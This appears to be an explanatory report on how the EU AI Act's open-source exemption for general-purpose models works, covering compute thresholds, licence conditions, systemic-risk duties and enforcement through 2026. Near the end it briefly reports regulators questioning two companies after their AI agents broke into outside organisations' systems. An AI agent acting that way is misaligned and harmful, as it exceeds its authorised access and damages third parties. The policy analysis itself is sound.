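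The Act also resolved the coalition's confusion about who belongs in the upper tier. The tier depends on systemic risk, which is judged mainly by training compute, so a three-person start-up selling a small model stays in the lower tier, while a non-profit that gives away a very large one falls in the upper tier.

### The Digital Omnibus of July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It did not change Articles 2(6), 2(8), 2(12) or 53 to 55. It replaced Article 25(4), which contains an open-source clause, but the new version still excludes general-purpose models from that clause's relief. The restated paragraph, shown on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, explicitly lists AI models among the things a third party may supply.

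The same regulation made breaches of Article 25(4) subject to fines under the Act. The unclear position of open model developers is therefore more serious, though not yet urgent. The article is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the relevant parts of that chapter to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amended Article 25(2) places a similar duty on developers of AI systems but lets them opt out. If another company turns a developer's system into a high-risk one, the original developer must help that company comply, unless the developer "has clearly specified" that nobody should change the system in this way. One sentence in the documentation would be enough. Article 25(4) has no such exception for developers of models.

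The Omnibus also narrowed the exemption in Article 2(12) without changing its wording. The exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, and the Omnibus added two more bans to that article, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans by supplying a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

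An open-source image generator must therefore have built-in safeguards, whatever its licence. Lawmakers did consider that open releases are hard to recall. Under Recital 12 of the Omnibus, the corrective measures expected of a provider should be reasonable for the particular system, including its distribution strategy, "such as open-source releases". It is unclear what a developer could do about copies already downloaded.

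### How much of this the coalition caused

Some of the timing supports the view that the coalition influenced the Act. Open Future described the July 2023 paper as input for the trilogue, and it appeared before negotiators had reached the relevant provisions. The final Act added a description of an AI component, which Parliament's text lacked, and replaced Parliament's single set of duties for all foundation models with two tiers.

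Most of the matching text, however, is older than the paper. Parliament's open-source exemption predates it by four months, and the Legal Affairs Committee's earlier version predates even GitHub's demands of October 2022. Parliament had also proposed the AI Office, and the Council had proposed the exemption for research systems. In each case, the coalition was asking lawmakers to keep something that one of the institutions had already written.

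The coalition asked that sharing components should not trigger "requirements targeting the AI value chain". The European Commission's *Recital 89* page has nearly the same phrase, in a passage relieving open-source suppliers of such requirements. The coalition was repeating a phrase from Parliament's Recital 12c, so the similarity does not show that lawmakers copied the coalition's paper. The list of what counts as monetisation in Recital 103 likewise comes from Parliament's Recital 12b.

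The tiers are more likely to reflect the coalition's influence, since Keller had proposed them in May 2023 and the coalition in July. But they are also an obvious compromise between regulating every model and regulating none, and Law and Krier had separately proposed stricter treatment for more dangerous models. The negotiators chose a different dividing line from the coalition's and wrote the computing threshold into the law, whereas the coalition had wanted the AI Office to set one.

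The most valuable concession, Article 53(2), is poor evidence of the paper's influence, because the coalition had not asked for it in July. It is closer to what the signatories of the April 2023 letter wanted for open general-purpose models, so the letter may have had a delayed effect. It is at least as plausible that negotiators became more willing to lighten the rules for open models because three large governments opposed any binding rules for models. Drafts from the last weeks of the trilogue, or accounts by participants, would be better evidence of the cause than the wording of the final text.

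The claim of influence is more direct for the later code of practice, where Osborne credits open-source advocates with a change in the third draft, published in March 2025. The documentation template no longer required a model to have an acceptable use policy, and developers could answer that none existed. His guide comes from an open-source organisation with an interest in claiming such successes, but it links a specific intervention to this change.

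## How the exemption works today, and why it stops at systemic risk

Article 53(2) leaves most of its terms undefined. Regulators now use the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued on 18 July, two weeks before the rules for these models took effect. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will follow them when enforcing the Act.

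Hugging Face hosts a plainer guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (4 August 2025). It comes with a small web app that takes a developer through the tests one at a time. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) describes the guide as joint work with Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation.

### Whether the Act covers the model at all

The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, and an unusually capable model below the threshold can still qualify.

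For many language models a developer can estimate the figure with one formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments a model is trained on. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it.

EleutherAI trained its largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That works out to 2.2 × 10^22 operations, about a fifth of the Commission's threshold. The April 2025 consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, which would have covered the model. The Commission explained the change by saying that several of its original reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that such models were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

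| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | Probably not general-purpose |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | Exempt if it meets the other conditions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Exempt if it meets the other conditions |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Exempt if it meets the other conditions |
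| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed to carry systemic risk, so not exempt |

The formula can overstate the computation used to train a model such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting the full number into the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations, which wrongly places the model in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token, and otherwise asks developers to count the operations the computer actually performs.

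Ranking small models by compute also gives odd results. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The guidelines also address EleutherAI's concern about checkpoints. They treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model, so checkpoints do not count as separate models and the Pythia suite contains at most 16 models.

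The Commission gives a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and it treats the uploader as the provider, whoever hosts the file. This suits GitHub and Hugging Face but is less comfortable for developers. The position of a student who uploads a free model still depends on what counts as commercial activity, which the Hugging Face guide calls "a somewhat open question". The guide points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, under which occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists are generally not commercial.

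The guide is less precise about research. One passage extends the research exemption to models "primarily" meant as scientific artefacts, a looser standard than the "sole purpose" test in Article 2(6).

### The licence, the business model and the published information

A licence that withholds any of the four rights in Article 53(2) (access, use, modification and distribution) does not qualify. The European Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms, and a developer may verify users' identities before a download if the checks do not discriminate unfairly. A licence fails if it

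- allows only research or non-commercial use;
- forbids redistribution;
- demands a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The rule on user numbers excludes Meta's Llama models from the exemption because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Hugging Face guide therefore lists the small Llama 3-8B as not exempt, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, as exempt. According to the guide, common software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT should qualify.

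The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. They first allow no limits on use beyond attribution and share-alike terms, but a few paragraphs later they permit "specific, safety-oriented terms" that are proportionate and non-discriminatory. BLOOM's licence, for example, bans a list of uses, including giving medical advice and predicting crime for law enforcement. Some of these bans look like safety terms in the Commission's sense, but it is unclear whether all of them are proportionate. If one is not, the provider could lose the exemption.

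The Commission has been more generous on monetisation than Recital 103 suggested. A company keeps the exemption if it sells optional support for a free model, or even a premium version with advanced features. It loses the exemption if users must buy support to get access, if businesses must pay but academics don't, or if the model is available only on the company's own site behind a fee or advertising. The Commission is stricter than the recital on personal data, since it excuses only uses for security.

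The last condition is that the developer publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product. This partly makes up for the documentation waiver, since a developer who conceals known limitations does not qualify. But the Commission has not specified how thorough the account of limitations must be.

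### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. For this threshold, developers must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data they later threw away. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they distilled into a smaller one.

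Because the parent model's compute is excluded, a developer could distil a large model into a smaller one, release the smaller one openly, and stay below 10^25 while keeping much of the larger model's ability. The compute estimate may also be off by 30 per cent, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 could be at 1.2 × 10^25.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers book computing time in advance, the deadline can fall before training ends. In the notification, the provider may use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the provider has the burden of proof. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers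 the argument.

This route could help open developers because the models that count as "most advanced" change over time. A university consortium that passes 10^25 some years after the leading companies did could reasonably argue that its model isn't among them. The Hugging Face guide suggests making this argument for very large models built mainly for research. If the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the upper tier and can be exempt again.

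The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including size, benchmark performance and how widely people in the EU use the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. Designation allows the Commission to cover distilled models that fall below the threshold, but only if someone notices them.

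The August 2025 guide identified no open-source model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, in large part because of the licence test. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* counted Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were public, among eight models above the threshold as of August 2024. The 2025 guide also places Mistral Large 2 above it, but Mistral had released that model's weights for research use only. The licences of these models would have ruled out the exemption even if it had covered models above the threshold.

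### What Article 55 requires once the weights are public

Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion. The open-source exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not apply to these models, so their providers must also prepare the required documentation and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative in the EU.

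The exemption stops at systemic risk because lawmakers based it on transparency. Under Recital 102, published weights and information count as a form of transparency, which justifies waiving other transparency duties but not tests of whether a model can help someone break into a power grid. Law and Krier had made the same distinction in 2023.

Evaluating a model is no harder for an open developer than for a closed one, and outsiders can repeat the tests. Reducing risk is much harder, because the Commission expects providers to keep doing it throughout the model's life and an open developer has no control over downloaded copies. In practice, most of the work has to happen before release, and for some risks the only effective measure may be not to publish the weights.

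Incident reporting is difficult for the developer of a downloaded model, who sees no usage logs and may learn of an attack from the news. A sensible regulator would judge such a developer on how it collects and follows up outside reports.

Protecting a model against theft makes sense until its release, but very little sense afterwards. The security commitment in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign to show that they comply, therefore ends when the developer makes the parameters available for download. Open developers had other worries about the code. In March 2025 Hugging Face objected that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency, a combination it considered bad for smaller organisations.

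### Developers who modify a model

Most people who download an open model change it, usually by fine-tuning. The Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the change is significant, which roughly means that it used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or training on about 5 trillion more tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test.

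A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure must use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk this is 3.3 × 10^22, more than 60 times lower than the limit in the example. The exemption does not require developers to publish the number of training tokens, so a developer who leaves it out can subject later modifiers to this lower limit.

People who become providers by modifying a model have to document only their own changes and the data they added, and they can claim the open-source exemption themselves. But anyone who substantially modifies a model with systemic risk must also meet the obligations in Article 55. Under the Commission's counting rules, a large enough modification could also push an exempt model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, because the original training counts towards the total.

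The one-third rule protects hobbyists and small firms well, but it is a poor measure of danger because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. Someone who removes them and republishes the model will not normally become a provider. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of small ones. The original provider of an open model with systemic risk should therefore assess what happens when someone else removes the safeguards.

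### Is the exemption too wide or too narrow?

The first argument that the exemption is too wide is that the Act lacks definitions, so a company can call a model open, keep its training data and methods secret, and still get lighter duties. This practice is known as open-washing. OLMo 2's developer published the model's training data, yet gets no more relief than a company that releases weights and a short manual. The coalition argued in 2023 that outsiders need the data to explain a model's faults, and by that standard the Act requires too little disclosure.

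The guidelines have closed part of this gap by excluding restrictive licences, and every provider must still publish a summary of its training content. As Osborne put it in his guide for Linux Foundation Europe, the exemptions "are not blank cheques". The benefit is also hardly large enough to decide how a large company releases its models, since an exempt developer avoids only preparing two sets of documents and perhaps paying for a representative.

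Below the systemic-risk threshold, Article 53 doesn't require any developer, open or closed, to mitigate risk. The related complaint that open developers do less to reduce risk is therefore aimed at the wrong provision. Anyone who wants more mitigation would do better to argue for a lower threshold or more systemic-risk designations.

In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva objects that the exemptions are very narrow, and the licence test supports her. A small laboratory that wants to share its work with researchers but charge large companies gets no exemption, although its model may be better documented than many that qualify. The usual reply, which seems right, is that such a licence has never been open-source in the ordinary sense, and that a law using the term should respect that meaning.

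The exemption may also narrow over time. Lawmakers fixed the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, and as computing gets cheaper, more open models will pass it without being near the frontier. The Commission can raise the figure through secondary legislation. Until it does, each of those developers will have to argue that its model should not be classed as a systemic risk.

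The stronger criticism is that the rules are unclear. A developer can read the Act, the guidelines and the Hugging Face guide and still not know whether a free upload counts as commercial or whether a ban on medical advice is proportionate. The code's early drafts added to the confusion. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the first draft contained requirements that open-source projects could not have met. The requirement for an acceptable use policy, which the third draft dropped, was also hard to reconcile with a licence test that forbids most restrictions on use.

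### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a non-profit with little income, the maximum is therefore 15 million euros. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that false or incomplete answers can also lead to fines. Models already on the market before August 2025, including Pythia, BLOOM and Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

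The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two days later that the Commission had also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said these companies had not published a training summary or had ignored informal enquiries. She said the security questions were largely about how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, which has little meaning for a model anyone can download.

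In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models. For an open model, such an order could affect only the files still hosted in repositories.

Attention then moved to closed models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The Commission had asked them for further details by late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves, including their compute. Open weights would only partly help with checking compute, because an inspector can count a model's parameters but not the tokens used to train it.

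None of these reports names a company questioned about an open-weight model. OpenAI has released some open weights, but the reported questions to it are about the agent incidents. Meta and Mistral, which have both published large models, did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The 30 or more companies in the copyright inquiry still probably include at least one open-weight developer, because the duty to publish a training summary applies to open models too.
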